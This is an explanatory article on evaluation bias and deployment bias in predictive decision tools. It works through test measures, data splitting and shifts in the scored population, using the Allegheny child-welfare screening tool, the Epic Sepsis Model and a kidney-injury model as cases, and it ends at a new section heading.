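# Evaluation bias and deployment bias in machine-learning decision systems: how they arise, how they differ and how to test for them

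## What evaluation bias and deployment bias are

Evaluation bias and deployment bias can each make a machine-learning system harmful even when its developers built it carefully and reported good results. Evaluation bias is an error in judging a model that occurs when the test data, the outcome or the measure does not represent the cases and conditions in which the model is used, so the reported quality figure is wrong for that setting. Deployment bias is harm from a mismatch between the problem developers built a model to solve and the way people actually use it. The reported figure may still be correct in this case, but it measures performance on a different task from the one the system is doing.

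The systems covered here score people to inform decisions about them. A child-protection agency may use a score to help decide which reports of suspected abuse to investigate, and a hospital may use one to warn staff that a patient is becoming dangerously ill. The people who must judge such a system often did not build it and may have only someone else's test result to rely on.

The definitions go back to Harini Suresh and John Guttag, computer scientists at MIT. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), they identified six sources of harm from machine learning, and they revised the list to seven in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021). They objected to the habit of blaming everything on "biased data", illustrating this with two imaginary colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her heart-attack model misses more women than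 men, adds more records of women, and the model improves. Her co-worker finds that his hiring model rates women as less suitable and also adds more records of women, but nothing changes, because his records contain human ratings that already put women at a disadvantage. The same remedy failed for him because the two models had similar symptoms with different causes.

### From past records to a decision

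In machine learning, a form of statistical inference, software derives a function from past cases and applies it to new ones. Suresh and Guttag trace the stages of developing and using a hypothetical loan-approval system, and the same stages occur with systems in a hospital or a child-protection agency.

A team first chooses a target population, such as everyone in the state or only people who have applied for a loan before. It draws a sample and records each person's features, such as income, occupation and debt history, and a label, here whether the person paid back an earlier loan. It then divides the sample. Of 1,000 people, 600 might serve as training data, from which the model learns, and 100 as validation data, which the team uses to compare candidate models. The remaining 300 are test data, which the team doesn't use until it has chosen the final model, because a model's performance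 on cases that helped shape it overstates its performance on new ones.

Training produces a function that turns features into a prediction. To test it, the team compares its predictions with what happened to the 300 people. The team may also run the model on a benchmark, a shared dataset on which many teams compare their models. The output is probably a number between 0 and 1, but a lender needs a yes or a no, so somebody has to set a threshold, the score at which the system recommends refusal or takes some other default action. Once the system is in service, loan officers read its output through an interface, and it scores new applicants. These applicants are the use population, and they may not resemble the people in the sample.

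### What the test measures

Most of the measures in a test report come from one small table. In this invented example, a tool scores 1,000 people and flags everyone whose score is at or above a threshold. Of those 1,000 people, 100 turn out to have the outcome the tool is meant to predict.

| | Had the outcome | Did not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
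| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags, here 180 of 900, or 20%. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 60 of 240, or 25%. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 people whom the tool classifies correctly, here 78%, which is lower than the 90% it would reach by flagging nobody.

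The positive predictive value depends on how common the outcome is. If only 20 people in 1,000 have it, and the sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same, the tool flags 12 people correctly and 196 wrongly. The share of flags that are correct falls from 25% to about 6%, even though the tool is unchanged.

A lower threshold raises sensitivity and usually the false positive rate. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) explains the AUC for child-protection reports as the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Because it depends only on the ranking,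 it would stay the same if every predicted risk were twice as high as it should be.

Calibration covers that gap. A model is well calibrated if predicted risks agree with observed rates, so that among people with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten has the outcome. One can ask the same of each group separately. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, write the condition for an outcome *Y*, a score *S* and a group *G* as

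P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = *g*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) for every group *g*.

Among people with the same score, the proportion who have the outcome should be the same in every group. This version also works for a score that is a rank from 1 to 20 rather than a probability.

### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag list biases in the same order, from data to decision. The first is historical bias, in which even perfectly measured data can carry a harmful state of the world into a model. Their example is word embeddings, numerical representations of words learned from large bodies of text, in which "nurse" lies close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men. Representation bias arises when the sample includes too few cases from part of the use population. Measurement bias arises when a recorded feature or label is a poor proxy for the thing of interest, as arrests are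 for crime in neighbourhoods that the police watch more closely. Aggregation bias comes from fitting a single model to groups for which the same feature means different things. Learning bias, added in 2021, comes from modelling choices that widen performance gaps. For example, compressing a model tends to preserve frequent patterns and lose rare ones.

Those five biases affect the model itself, but evaluation bias and deployment bias can arise without doing so, so even a sound model can be subject to either.

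The standard example of evaluation bias is software that analyses faces. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that commercial products performed far worse on images of dark-skinned women. Such images made up only 7.4% of Adience, a common benchmark, and 4.4% of another, IJB-A. A program that failed on every one of them could still have scored above 92% on Adience, so developers using that benchmark had little reason to notice the problem.

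In the 2019 version of their framework, Suresh and Guttag listed two causes of evaluation bias: unrepresentative test cases and an unsuitable measure. In the 2021 version, they defined the bias by the benchmark data alone and said that the choice of measure can make it worse. Later authors, such as Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) in *ECHO*, tend to keep both causes. The wider definition is more useful for agencies and hospitals, because the wrong measure can mislead them just as badly as the wrong test cases.

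Deployment bias covers two situations. In one, an organisation applies the model to a different task. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a tool that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, which some judges have also used to help set the length of a sentence, although nobody tested it for that purpose. In the other, the organisation uses the model for its intended task, but the developers tested it as if it acted alone, when in practice people and institutions interpret its output and act on it. A worker may follow the output despite better evidence against it, which is automation bias, or may notice only the scores that confirm an existing opinion. Tantalaki and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which an organisation lets a model built to assist people act on its own. In all these situations, the test result is a poor guide to the consequences of using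 the model.

### The same distinction in symbols

Suresh and Guttag also write the path as a chain of functions, which is perhaps the quickest way to keep the two biases apart.

Let *X* be the features and *Y* the outcome that one would ideally like to capture. Developers never have these directly. They have recorded stand-ins, *X*′ and *Y*′, for a sample of people, and from these they derive the model *f*, which maps a person's recorded features to a prediction. To test it they apply an evaluation function *k* to the model and to a set of test cases, and obtain a measure of quality *E*:

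*E* = *k*(*f*, *X*′, *Y*′)

If *k* computes sensitivity, for example, *E* is 60% for the table above. (In the 2019 version, the measure is *M*.) The developers may have obtained the test cases differently from the training cases, through a separate sampling procedure.

In service, a new person arrives with features *x*. There is also outside information *z*, which the model does not have. A function *h* turns the prediction and the outside information into a real decision *d*:

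*d* = *h*(*f*(*x*), *z*)

*h*, which is usually not a formula, stands for everything that lies between a score and an action, including the rules about thresholds, the layout of the screen, the worker's judgement and the supervisor's habits.

Evaluation bias is a fault in *E*. Either *k* computes something unsuitable, or the test cases and their recorded outcomes are the wrong ones. Deployment bias enters at *h*, when people or institutions act on the prediction in a way the developers did not foresee.

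The first equation does not contain *h*, so better test data alone cannot reveal what workers will do with a score. Because *E* does not appear in the second equation, a misleading test result does not directly change any individual decision. It affects the people being scored only through those who rely on it, for instance when it leads a hospital to buy the tool, pick a threshold or see no reason to switch the tool off. Suresh and Guttag say that the categories can overlap, and other researchers dispute how distinct they are in practice.

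### Test and use, not training and test

Evaluation bias depends on whether the test resembles how the system will be used. Some people define it more loosely as a mismatch between training data and testing data, but that is the wrong comparison.

Suresh and Guttag remark that data from Boston may not represent Indianapolis. Suppose developers train a model on Boston records and test it on a random 30% of those records, which they held back from training. The training and test data match about as closely as they can, but if the customer is in Indianapolis, the test result may still be far off, which is evaluation bias. If the developers instead test the model on Indianapolis records, the training and test data differ and the result may be disappointing, but it is a sound estimate of how the model will perform there. The model may well still suffer from representation bias, because it was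 trained on Boston records.

Researchers value external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a place or period not used to build it. This helps only to the extent that the place or period resembles the one in which people will use the model.

A test set can be too similar to the training data. Chouldechova and colleagues found that in the first test of the Allegheny child-welfare tool, siblings from the same report could be split between the training and test sets. Such similarity makes a model look better than it is, because part of the answer was already in the training data. The looser definition would still count it as a strength.

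### Error and unfairness

The word "bias" has two meanings in this field, and people switch between them. Statisticians use it for systematic error, where a figure is off in a consistent direction. In ordinary speech it means worse treatment of some group. AcaWiki's *Bias in Computer Systems*, an online summary of a 1996 article by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, quotes them using the word in the second sense, for computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others.

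Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as "deviation from a standard", which covers both meanings. The standard may be statistical, moral or legal, and the same thing can meet one standard and violate another. In figures they cite, women held 7.8% of jobs in aerospace engineering and 97% in speech and language pathology. Both professions deviate from the make-up of the population, but whether either deviation is also morally wrong depends on the moral standard and on how the deviation arose. Developers may even introduce a statistical bias on purpose, for instance by training a health-care allocation system on data that reflect a fairer distribution than the present one.

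A systematic error in *E* turns into unequal treatment when the error is concentrated in one group and somebody acts on the result. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80% in group A and 40% in group B, and nine in ten of the people with the outcome in the test data belong to A. The overall sensitivity in the test is then 76%. If the two groups are equally common among people with the outcome in the use population, the true sensitivity there is 60%, so the test overstates it by 16 percentage points. The error is unfair because it falls mostly on group B, where the tool misses three in five of the people who needed attention, compared with one in five in group A. An agency that has read only the 76% figure will put the tool into service without knowing about this difference.

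Evaluation bias and deployment bias do not necessarily lead to discrimination. An overstated AUC may mislead a buyer equally about every group, which is evaluation bias but not discrimination. Deployment can create a disparity that was not in the scores, for instance if staff follow high scores for one group and disregard them for another. Whether a flag is a benefit or a burden depends on the action it triggers. A false alarm in a hospital may lead to an unnecessary blood test. In child protection, it can lead to an investigator visiting a family, while a missed case can leave a child in danger.

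### Earlier names for the same ideas

Friedman and Nissenbaum examined 17 computer systems and sorted the biases they found into three categories. Preexisting bias comes from society, and technical bias comes from the system's design. Emergent bias appears only once people use the finished system, because the users or the state of knowledge differ from what the designers assumed. Emergent bias is the earlier concept closest to deployment bias.

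Danks and London list five sources of algorithmic bias, two of which concern use. Transfer context bias arises when people use a model outside its intended settings, as when a health-care algorithm moves from a research hospital to a rural clinic with different patients and fewer resources. Interpretation bias can arise even inside the intended setting, when an algorithm's output is not the information its user needs. They describe a surveillance system that ranks people by "surveillance value". The number might represent uncertainty about someone's identity or the probability that the person is doing something suspicious at that moment, and a user who mistakes one for the other will watch the wrong people. Danks and London grant that one could blame the user for both problems, but argue that much of what people call algorithmic bias is of this kind. Deployment bias covers both problems.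 None of the five sources corresponds to evaluation bias, because they all concern making or using a model, not testing it.

They also point out that how a failure is classified depends on the system's stated purpose. Suppose a self-driving car trained only on American roads fails in Britain. The same failure is a transfer problem if its makers meant the car for the United States, and a training-data problem if they meant it for the whole world. Telling the two apart requires a written statement of intended use that specifies whom the tool scores, when, for which decision, who makes that decision and what outcome they have in mind.

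### Two systems in service

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool has been in use since August 2016 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. It helps hotline staff decide whether to screen in a report of suspected maltreatment (send it for investigation) or screen it out (close it without investigation). The law requires an investigation of "child protective services" reports, according to a summary of an evaluation from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The tool is mainly used for the remaining "general protective services" reports, which the county may dismiss. Many of these concern a risk of harm. The tool uses records of earlier child-welfare contact, jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health to produce a score from 1 to 20, in which each step originally represented 5% of cases.

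The outcome that the score predicts has changed. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, version 1, which ran until November 2018, combined two models. One predicted whether a child would be living away from home within two years because of a serious safety problem. The other predicted whether a child whose report the county had screened out would be reported again within two years. The screener saw only the highest score that any child on the report received from either model. Since version 2, the tool has predicted only court-ordered removal from home. Allegheny County's public web page about the system, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely as the likelihood that a child will experience harm.

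Under the rules that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) set out that April, the default is to screen in when the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16, and to screen out when the score is 1 to 12 and the household has no child under 7. In both cases the screener sees a high-risk or low-risk label instead of the number. Supervisors can override either default. No investigator or caseworker sees the score after the decision to investigate. In the notation above, *x* is the family's records, *z* includes anything the caller said that is not in the records, and *h* consists of the default rules, the screener and the supervisor.

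The Epic Sepsis Model works on a much shorter timescale. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health record software, released the first version of the model in 2018 and the second in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed both versions in hospitals that calculated a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for adults in the emergency department or on a ward. Version 1 has fixed coefficients, while hospitals can fit version 2 to their own past patients. Version 2's inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication. By Epic's count, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100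 organisations still used version 1.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Where the model is in use, an alert goes out once the score passes the hospital's threshold. A nurse or doctor who can see the patient then decides whether to order blood cultures, start antibiotics or do nothing.

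## Choosing test data that match the people the tool will score

The written statement of intended use comes first, because it determines which cases belong in the test.

### Starting from a written intended use

Chouldechova and colleagues describe how Allegheny County meant its hotline to use the first version of the screening tool. Set out as a statement of intended use for the model that predicted removal from home, their description looks roughly like this:

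| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Whom does the tool score? | Every child named in a report of suspected maltreatment to the county hotline |
| When? | After the call screener has gathered information and entered a personal rating of risk and safety, but before the screener consults a supervisor |
| For which decision? | Whether to send someone to investigate in person |
| Who decides? | The call screener and the supervisor |
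| Which outcome does it predict? | Removal of the child from home within two years, if the county investigates |
| What is it not for? | Showing that an allegation is true, deciding on services for a family, or screening calls without a human decision |

The tool scores every reported child, so the test should cover them all. The researchers had 76,964 records, one for each child on each report, but they trained and tested their models on only the 46,503 from reports that the county had investigated, because outcomes for most of the other children were missing. This excluded about 40% of the records.

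The test can use only information available when the tool produces its score. This excludes anything an investigator later finds in the home, because the screener does not have it during the call. It also excludes the allegation itself, because the tool uses only administrative records. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that the tool can miss an acute incident that the caller describes, such as a fresh injury in a family with little history. An evaluator who tests only the tool therefore learns little about how well the hotline handles those calls.

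A looser statement, such as "identifies children at risk", would fit almost any test set and so rule out none.

### Ways of splitting the data

Holding back test records guards against overfitting. *A Systematic Review of Sophisticated Predictive and Prescriptive Analytics in Child Welfare* (Hall, Sage and colleagues, 2023) describes overfitting as a model learning the patterns in its training data almost perfectly but failing on new cases. How a team picks the held-back records determines which failures the test can detect.

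The simplest method is to pick test records at random. This exposes a model that has memorised its training records, but only if each person appears once and has no connection to anyone else in the data. Child-welfare records meet neither condition. The 76,964 Allegheny records concerned 47,305 children on 36,840 reports, so each report named about two children on average, and many children appeared more than once.

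Splitting by person or by family puts all the records of one person, or of a group of related people, in either the training data or the test data. The test then shows how the model performs on people who weren't in the training data, though only people from the same place and the same years. Hospital data also need this kind of split. In *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*, Cao (2024) divided the data by patient because the 165,359 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan belonged to only 97,506 patients.

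A split by time trains the model on earlier cases and tests it on later ones, as happens when the tool is in use. It can reveal the effect of new laws, treatments and record-keeping habits. Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on about 250,000 patient encounters from January to May 2023 and tested it on encounters from March to August 2024, with no overlap between the two groups. They also calculated the AUC for each week of the test period and found no decline, although a period of under six months is short for detecting one. The same person can still appear in both the training and test data after a split by time, so a team has to check for that separately.

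Splitting by site holds out whole hospitals or counties for testing. This is the test that matters most to a buyer, because the buyer's own site contributed no data to the model. Even within one organisation, results can differ greatly between sites. Cao built a model from the records of 118 hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and its AUC at individual hospitals ranged from 0.615 to 0.985. Some of that range must be chance, because a small hospital has few cases of the outcome, but none of it would have been visible in a single national figure.

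A team should choose test data that differ from the training data in the same ways as the people the tool will score. A county that builds a tool from its own records needs to split those records by family and by time. A hospital that buys a finished product needs to test it on its own patients.

### The error in the first Allegheny test

The researchers who built the Allegheny tool held back a random 30% of the records and trained the model on the other 70%. After the tool went into service, they found two mistakes in this procedure, both of which made the published figures too high.

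The random split put some children in both the training and test data, under different reports, and it also separated siblings on the same report. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the separated siblings the main cause of the inflated result, because siblings on one report tend to have the same outcome. Suppose a report names three children, and two are in the training data and the third is in the test data. The model has then learned from two records nearly identical to the third child's, with the same parents and family history, and from those two children's outcomes. When a call comes in to the hotline, nobody knows yet what will happen to any of the children, so the model can't have learned from a sibling's outcome on that report.

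The other mistake was choosing the features on the full data, before setting any records aside for testing. The team picked 71 of about 800 features by how clearly each one was associated with removal from home. If none of 800 features had a real connection with the outcome, about 40 would still pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance. Some of those chance associations come from the records later used as test data, so the test appears to confirm them. To avoid this, a team has to choose its features using the training data alone.

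For the corrected test, the researchers split the data into 32,086 training records and 14,417 test records, with no child or report appearing in both sets. They could not simply re-test the original model because its features had been chosen using all the data, so they built a replica and chose its features again using only the training records. They also tried several alternative models. The table shows the results when each model flags the 25% of cases with the highest scores.

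| Model | AUC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with all features | 0.70 | 49% | 21% |
| Replica of the Allegheny tool | 0.74 | 54% | 20% |
| Support vector machine | 0.77 | 57% | 20% |
| Random forest | 0.77 | 58% | 20% |
| XGBoost | 0.80 | 61% | 19% |

The first two models use logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted features. The one with all the features does worse than the replica, which is typical of overfitting. Random forest and XGBoost combine hundreds of decision trees and can pick up more complicated patterns. Hall and colleagues call an AUC from 0.70 to 0.80 "fair" and one from 0.80 to 0.90 "good", so the best alternative only just counts as "good".

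The figure of 0.80 may still be slightly too high. When a team compares five models on the same test records, luck partly determines which one scores highest. With more than 14,000 records, the effect is probably small. Hall and colleagues found that child-welfare studies that tried more algorithms reported better performance. This could mean that trying more algorithms finds better models, or that it makes a high score by luck more likely.

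Chouldechova and colleagues say that finding the mistakes earlier would not have affected whether or how the county deployed the tool. They are right that the correction changed only the estimate of the model's quality and not the model. It is harder to say whether a lower estimate should have changed the county's decision, because that depends on the minimum performance the county would have accepted. An organisation can answer that question convincingly only if it sets the minimum before it sees the result. Chouldechova and colleagues also describe the corrected figures as estimates under ideal conditions, and conditions in Allegheny had changed by the time the tool went into service.

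### A change in the law after the data ended

The Allegheny records ran from April 2010 to July 2014. On 31 December 2014, an amendment to Pennsylvania's Child Protective Services Law widened the group of people required to report suspected abuse, and the number of reports rose. The county introduced the tool in August 2016, so it scored families only after the change, using a model trained and tested entirely on records from before it. Splitting the old records differently, even by year, could not have shown the effect of the amendment.

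Chouldechova and colleagues expected the amendment to damage the model that predicted whether someone would report a child again the most, because more people now had a duty to report. They thought the model for removal from home might hold up better, because the same risk factors could still predict removal even with more reports. They could not test this without records from after the change. The reform also created a statewide hotline, and county staff handled calls from the hotline slightly differently from the county's own calls, so the written statement of intended use would also have needed revising.

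A change of this kind can alter who is scored (covariate shift, a change in P(*X*)), how common the outcome is (label shift, a change in P(*Y*)), or how the features relate to the outcome (concept shift, a change in P(*Y* | *X*)). These shifts often occur together, but each calls for a different check.

### When different people are scored

If more people have to report suspected abuse, the hotline will receive reports about families it would not have heard about before. This can immediately change how many calls the tool flags. Scores of 18 to 20 originally covered the riskiest 15% of past cases, but they may cover 10% or 25% of cases in a different set of families.

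As the previous section showed, overall sensitivity also changes with the mix of groups. Each group's figure counts in proportion to its share of the people who have the outcome. With a sensitivity of 90% in group A and 60% in group B, a test in which group A supplies 95% of those people gives

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%.

If group A makes up only 60% of them in the use population, the tool achieves

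0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 60% = 78%.

An organisation can do this calculation before running its own tests if the developer reports sensitivity for each group and the organisation knows its own mix of groups. The weights are easy to get wrong because they are each group's share of the people with the outcome, not of everyone scored. Suppose group A makes up 60% of everyone scored, but the outcome is twice as common in group B. Group A then accounts for only 43% of the people with the outcome, and overall sensitivity is 73%. The calculation also assumes that the developer's figure for each group holds where the organisation will use the tool.

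*Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face-analysis software, gave the original example of benchmarks that hid a difference in accuracy between groups. To expose it, they assembled a set of images with a more even balance of sex and skin colour, and reported results for each combination separately.

### When the outcome is more or less common

The previous section's invented example showed that the share of correct flags falls as the outcome becomes rarer. A short formula gives the size of the drop. Take a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which means that it leaves 90% of the people without the outcome unflagged. If *p* is the share of people who have the outcome, the share of flags that are correct is

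0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

In a group of 1,000 people where 20% have the outcome, the tool flags 160 people correctly and 80 wrongly, so 67% of its flags are right. If only 5% have the outcome, it flags 40 correctly and 95 wrongly, so 30% are right. Staff who had read the first figure would be surprised that most flags are wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to Allegheny. Of the children whose reports the county investigated before it had the tool, 13% were living away from home within two years. At that rate, the XGBoost model's sensitivity and false positive rate imply that about 32% of its flags would be correct. If the wider duty to report had brought in mostly milder cases and halved the rate of removal to 6.5%, that share would have fallen to about 18%, even if the model ranked families as well as before. A rough estimate of how common the outcome will be is enough to predict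 this drop without building a new model.

### When the same facts mean something different

The relation between features and outcome can change even if the people and the rate of the outcome stay much the same. For example, an earlier report about a family may be a weaker sign of danger when more people have a duty to report. Detecting such a change requires outcomes from the new setting, because comparing the ages or incomes of old and new cases will not reveal it.

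Test data from one ward of a hospital may not match the patients in another. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compared patients with and without sepsis in nine hospital services. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables differed significantly between the two groups, but in intensive care only 37.7% did. Several measurements that doctors routinely use to recognise sepsis, including white blood cell count and creatinine, did not separate the groups in some services. Only lactate was consistently associated with sepsis in all nine.

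These percentages probably exaggerate the contrast, because statistical significance also depends on how many patients each service treats. But fixed-rule scoring systems lost accuracy in the services where their components became less informative, which suggests that the differences matter in practice. The machine-learning models in the same study were more stable.

### The Epic Sepsis Model outside its maker's data

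In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model. They tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the university's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), including 843 with sepsis, or about one in eight of those flagged. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%).

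The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* says that Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The gap between that figure and the Michigan team's may not be due only to different patients, because the two analyses also measured sepsis differently. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment when a clinician acted. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies and discarded scores that came after treatment had begun. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Epic's figure therefore did not apply to the question the Michigan team was asking, but the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the patients.

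Epic disputed the findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning a hospital does before switching the model on. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

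The objection about the threshold does not affect the main result, because the AUC does not depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed at least as many cases, and Jercich notes that 6 was within the range Epic recommended. The tool could have helped the 183 patients, who make up 7% of the patients with sepsis, but it raised about 38 flags for each of them.

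Epic's argument about tuning is stronger, though it supports the critics as much as the company. Two Epic clinicians wrote in *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), a post from the same month, that predictive models need analysis and tuning to work properly in each setting, and that Epic offers every health system a tool to measure the sepsis model on its own patients. If models do need this local work, a performance figure from elsewhere is not enough to justify using the sepsis model. Version 1 also had fixed coefficients, so a hospital could adjust the threshold and the response to alerts but not how the model ranked patients.

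Other tests of version 1 produced very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in earlier external validations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. If so, hospitals with more sepsis differ both in the share of flags that are correct and in the kind of patients who don't have sepsis, which makes the model's ranking less accurate.

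### The newer version at four health systems

Wong and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they applied one definition of sepsis and one method to 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Each health system had fitted version 2 of the model to its own past patients before introducing it. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model would flag 60% of the sepsis cases.

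| Health system | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUC | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Version 1, which ran in the background on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic's own tests of version 2 at three sites had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. This time Epic's figures were about right on average, but they understated how much the model's performance varies between hospitals.

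MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its flags were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The sites also needed different thresholds. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

The test also left out some patients whom a hospital has to treat. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available yet, and they excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, a sensitivity of 60% falls to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

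Part of the difference in AUC probably comes from which patients were in the data. Half of the encounters at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, which suggests that many were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Typical stays at Michigan and Oregon were several times longer. A study by Dutta and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, shows how much the mix of patients can affect AUC. Using the same definition of sepsis, they found an AUC of 0.89 for version 2 across 198,494 encounters, but 0.75 among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% of whom had sepsis. Emergency visits without admission made up 68% of all encounters, and only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis. Such patients are fairly easy to rank below the seriously ill.

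Both figures are correct, and the written intended use determines which one applies. A hospital that wants alerts for every arriving patient can use 0.89. If it plans to monitor patients after admission, it should expect a figure closer to 0.75.

### A kidney model from a mostly male population

In 2019, researchers at DeepMind published a model that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead with an AUC of 0.921. They had trained and tested it on the records of 703,782 US veterans, 94% of whom were men. In their own test, the model caught 56.0% of episodes in men but only 44.8% in women.

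The model was not public, so Cao approximated a simpler decision-tree version that DeepMind had also described. The training data came from 178,453 hospitalizations of veterans. Cao then tested the model on other veterans and on patients at the University of Michigan, about half of whom were women.

For any kidney injury in the next 48 hours, the model's AUC was 0.820 among veterans and 0.847 at Michigan. For injuries of stage 2 or worse, the AUC fell from 0.774 among veterans to 0.655 at Michigan, a drop that a buyer who checked only the first result would have missed. The model also overestimated the risk at Michigan, more for women than for men. For stage 3 or worse, where the difference between the sexes was largest, the AUC at Michigan was 0.763 for women and 0.827 for men. Among veterans it was 0.711 for women and 0.839 for men.

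Cao tested whether the model did worse for women because it had been trained on too few of them. Only 94 women in all the VA data developed an injury of stage 3 or worse during their stay. Cao continued the training on a separate set of Michigan patients, which added 10 decision trees to the original 160. At Michigan, the AUC for stage 2 or worse rose to 0.818, and for stage 3 or worse it rose to 0.855 for women and 0.886 for men. When Cao tested the extended model on the veterans again, the AUC was still lower for women (0.691) than for men (0.828).

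A shortage of women in the training data therefore cannot fully explain the difference in performance. Cao also compared female veterans with Michigan women of similar average age, race and rates of kidney disease and heart failure, and the model still performed differently for the two groups. The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* gives differences in how the VA treats men and women as a likely reason. That would be a concept shift, which adding training data from women at another hospital would not fix, but the researchers inferred it by ruling out other explanations and did not observe it directly.

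The University of Michigan article also says that the gap among veterans grew after the update, but the data are too sparse to support that. The 95% confidence interval for women ran from 0.652 to 0.770 before the update and from 0.632 to 0.750 after it, so the two results are hard to tell apart. Cao's test produced a prediction for each patient every six hours. Of the 41,443 predictions for female veterans, only 88 were followed by an injury of stage 3 or worse. One patient can account for several of those 88, so they probably came from about 20 women, and the intervals understate the true uncertainty. An organisation planning a test for a particular group should count the people in that group who have the outcome, because even a very large set of records can include too few of them to settle the question.

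## Choosing the outcome, the measure and the moment of prediction

Besides choosing test data, developers have to choose what to predict, how to grade the predictions and which predictions to count. If they choose any of these poorly, the test can measure the wrong thing and give a misleading result, even when the test data match the use population exactly.

### Removal from home as a stand-in for danger

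A call screener needs to know whether a child is in danger, but no database records danger. The Allegheny researchers therefore predicted removal from home, which the county does record. Chouldechova and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. First, removal is directly observable and, in their view, a good proxy for severe maltreatment. Second, call screeners do not decide whether a child is removed. If the model had predicted whether staff would confirm an allegation, a high score might have made them more likely to confirm it, which would have made the model appear correct.

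The other outcome in the first version, a new report within two years, worked badly. Before the tool was introduced, 53% of the children whose reports the county screened out were the subject of another report within two years. A county review of the scores concluded that the risk of a new report was a poor guide to which families needed an investigation, because people report a family again for many reasons that do not call for protective services. Even very accurate predictions of this outcome would have been little help to a screener.

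Removal is also an imperfect measure because it records what caseworkers and courts did, not what happened to the child. If they remove Black children more readily than White children who are in equal danger, the records exaggerate the danger to Black children. Differences in who reports and investigates families can add to the distortion. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but their test compares scores only with removals, so it cannot show how large the problem is. Estimating its size would require a second measure of danger that does not depend on the same decisions.

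### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

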